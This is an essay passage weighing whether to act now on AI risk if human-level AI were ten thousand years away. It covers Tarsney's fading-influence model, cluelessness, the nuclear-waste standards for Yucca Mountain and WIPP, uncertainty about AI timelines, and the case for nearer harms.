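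Fading alone doesn't necessarily defeat the impersonal case for acting, because the stakes are so large. If a good future would contain 10^30 lives, as in Bostrom's cautious estimate, one part in 22,000 is still more than 10^25 lives. But if the effect fades by 1 part in 100 each year, the remainder is worth far less than a single life.

Tarsney tests the idea by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. The money could save about 333 lives through public health programs in poor countries, or buy about 20,000 hours of work on preventing human extinction. He assumes, very cautiously, that if everyone on Earth worked only on preventing extinction for a thousand years, they would lower the risk of extinction in that time by one percentage point. On that assumption, the $1 million would lower the risk by 2 parts in 100 trillion.

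Even so, preventing extinction does more expected good if people eventually settle the stars and the cancelling rate is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If people stay on Earth, the rate has to be below about 1 in 80 million a year, which is very demanding. But if the money lowers the risk by one part in 10 billion, and the civilisation it protects is a hundred times as valuable as today's, a rate below about 1 in 170 a year is enough.

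Tarsney's million dollars starts to do good after a thousand years, while work aimed only at an AI ten thousand years away would have to last all ten thousand years before it did any. He also finds that allowing for uncertainty about the rate strengthens the case for the far future, but makes it depend more on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such chances decide what to do, and many reject it.

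### What might last

It's easy to make a lasting difference if it doesn't have to matter. Tarsney points out that anyone could bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident it would still be there in a million years.

No organisation is close to ten thousand years old. The Catholic Church is nearly 2,000. Tarsney suggests that a constitution might protect good institutions if it were strong enough to resist bad leaders and flexible enough to adapt. But institutions that survive often change their purpose, as when medieval universities that trained priests and lawyers came to train engineers.

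Knowledge can last ten thousand years. People in the Middle East began growing wheat more than ten thousand years ago, and billions of people eat it today. However, people in China, Mexico and New Guinea took up farming independently, so somebody else would probably have started if the first wheat farmers hadn't. Similarly, a theorem about AI safety proved this year will still be true in the year 12,000, but later researchers would have had thousands of years to find it themselves. A safety method designed for today's neural networks might also not work on a machine built on principles nobody has thought of yet.

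Values could last if a society settled into an arrangement that was very hard to leave. Early choices would then matter a great deal, but Tarsney admits that we may not understand societies well enough to know which choices those are. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI makes it possible to fix values for billions of years, so a ten-thousand-year delay would postpone that possibility. Until AI arrived, a set of values would have to survive about 400 generations of children who might disagree with their parents.

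Invested money can grow over centuries. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to lend out and invest for two hundred years, and the funds eventually paid out several million dollars. But a fund meant to last ten thousand years would have to survive fifty such periods. If it had a 90 percent chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving them all.

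Extinction is a much clearer case of a lasting effect. If humanity dies out this century, it will still be extinct in ten thousand years, and Tarsney thinks the chance of a replacement civilisation appearing is no more than one in a million per year. So the best thing people today could do about a very distant AI may be to survive the other dangers and leave the AI to their descendants.

### Not knowing which way an effect will go

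An action's effects might also last but prove harmful. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no rational person "would guide his choice by any forecast that went beyond a few centuries". Philosophers now call this problem cluelessness. It leaves us unable to say whether an action's expected effect is good or bad, whereas fading makes that effect small.

Even trivial acts have this problem. If you hold a door for a stranger, you may slightly change when that person conceives a child, and so which child is born. After enough generations, the world's whole population could consist of different people. A common reply is that we have no more reason to expect a tyrant among the new people than among the old, so these unknown effects cancel out when we compare our options.

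That reply is reasonable for holding doors, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that it doesn't work when there are particular reasons on both sides. Money for AI safety might produce methods that save humanity. It might also lead companies to build dangerous systems sooner by making AI more useful, or persuade people that the problem is already solved. Even preventing a nuclear war makes it more likely that people will survive long enough to build a dangerous AI. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, and nobody knows how to weigh them over ten thousand years.

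Tarsney's model doesn't settle this, because he assumes that people can give each outcome an exact probability. He cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell toward chance, but stayed above it, as the forecasts extended to five years ahead. Tarsney knows of no large set of forecasts for a century or more that would show how quickly accuracy declines.

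He thinks that ignorance limits us more than weakness does. Someone with ordinary human powers who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it. We don't know enough to write that book, and that seems to be a decisive objection to most specific plans to influence an AI in the year 12,000. The objection is much weaker against work on systems that companies are building now, because researchers can test and correct those systems.

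### Nuclear waste and the next million years

At least one government has planned ten thousand years ahead. In 1992 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write safety standards for nuclear waste that the government meant to bury at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 2001 the EPA required the site to keep radiation below set limits for 10,000 years. It said that it already used this period for other long-lived hazardous waste, that many other countries used it for nuclear waste, and that longer projections were too uncertain to regulate by.

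The National Academy of Sciences had advised that there was no scientific basis for ending the standards at 10,000 years, because scientists could model most of the site's geology for about a million years and the greatest danger might come after hundreds of thousands of years. Neptunium-237, one of the materials in the waste, takes over two million years to lose half its radioactivity. By law the standards had to be consistent with the Academy's advice, so the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year limit in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004).

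The ruling was about what Congress had required, so it doesn't establish that people owe anything to the distant future. The suit also didn't depend on harm to future people. One member of the groups that sued lived 18 miles from the mountain, and the D.C. Circuit held that a plan to bury 70,000 tons of waste nearby already harmed him, even though radiation might not reach his town for thousands of years.

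EPA's new rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), covers a million years. It limits a neighbour's dose from the site to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. EPA set a looser limit for the later period partly because the projections become less reliable. To avoid predicting how society will change, it applied the limits to a hypothetical person who lives as people in the nearest town do today. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to abandon the site.

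The US government buries waste from nuclear weapons at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. Because someone might drill into the waste by accident, regulators had to consider what future societies might be like. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how four teams of experts imagined the societies that might live nearby over the next 10,000 years. The study relied on expert judgment because no experiment or model could answer the question. One team, Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, worked out how people might break in, as a basis for designing warnings, in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*.

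Another panel then designed the warnings. One team included an anthropologist, an archaeologist and an astronomer who searched for alien intelligence. *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* lists the panel's principles, which include telling the truth, repeating the message in words, pictures and scientific diagrams, and building the markers from materials nobody would want to steal.

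The regulators didn't expect too much of any of this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a safety assessment can't count on guards or other active controls for more than 100 years after the site closes. *The use of protective barriers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* therefore looked for physical barriers that could protect the site for the remaining 9,900. Under the Code's section *Passive institutional controls*, the plant's operators can claim some benefit from markers and records, but only for several hundred years, and they can never assume that warnings will keep everyone out.

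People can plan ten thousand years ahead for nuclear waste because they create the hazard themselves and can bury it in rock, away from people. They can't do this with an AI that nobody has designed. A future driller might hit the waste without knowing it was there, whereas people who build human-level AI will probably know what they are building. They will be in a much better position than we are to make it safe, and a warning from us would help only if they had forgotten why it might be dangerous.

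### When the date is uncertain

The discussion so far has assumed that strong AI is certain to be ten thousand years away. Nobody can be certain of that, and a small chance that it arrives earlier changes what people should do.

Suppose someone gives a 90 percent chance to a ten-thousand-year wait and a 10 percent chance to arrival within decades. A research programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if AI came soon, and by the same amount in ten thousand years if its effects lasted. At a cancelling rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected reductions are

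soon: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 percentage points;

late: 0.9 × 1 × e^(−10) ≈ 0.00004 percentage points.

The early possibility is a ninth as likely as the late one, but it accounts for about 2,400 times as much of the benefit, so this person should act mainly on that 10 percent chance.

The result depends on how fast influence fades. If the stakes are the same at both dates, the early possibility counts for more only when the cancelling rate is above about 1 in 4,600 a year. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the late possibility would count for over three times as much as the early one. For safety research, the rate is almost certainly much higher than both of these, because later researchers would repeat the work.

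Ten percent is also low compared with current forecasts. In July 2026 Toby Ord gave an even chance that by 2038 AI would be able to take over the world, if it had that aim, and to at least double the pace of science. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. Such forecasts can be wrong. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. But Ord already allows for a great deal of doubt, since his 80 percent range runs from about three years to more than a century.

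Ord warns politicians not to use this uncertainty to pick whichever date they like. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within a year or in ten, the town below it needs an evacuation plan now and should start on earthworks to divert the lava. Similarly, some people can work on today's AI systems while others build institutions that might take a decade to become useful. A five-year project might lose half its expected value because AI could arrive first, but still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker one.

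It's also a mistake to treat everything beyond some horizon as equally remote. In 2016 most of the experts Oren Etzioni surveyed thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon." *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that a long wait is no reason to ignore a catastrophe. Those 25 years end in 2041, now only 15 years away.

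### The case for nearer harms

Ng thought the effect of AI on jobs was a bigger worry than evil machines. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) repeats his line about Mars and argues that because researchers and policymakers have limited resources, they should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It accepts that people will eventually have to deal with the existential risk, but calls the prospect of general intelligence remote, partly because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That evidence is out of date, as agents now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

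The argument about limited resources doesn't depend on that evidence, and it would be very strong if the ten-thousand-year wait were certain. At Tarsney's figure of about $3,000 per life saved, a billion dollars spent on public health would save roughly 330,000 people. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within decades and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. That is a 1 percent risk of eight billion deaths, or 80 million expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, a billion dollars of safety work would save more lives in expectation than the same money spent on public health if it removed more than about 1/240 of that risk.

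Nobody knows whether it would. But if someone gives early arrival a chance of only 1 in 1,000, the same billion dollars would have to remove over 40 percent of the risk, which is hard to believe. So the disagreement about priorities depends largely on how likely early arrival is and how much safety work can achieve.

Some work helps with harm from both present and future AI. Brookings supports research on why present systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and suggests this research might also give clues about more powerful systems. Even if human-level AI takes ten thousand years, people will have had more reliable machines in the meantime.
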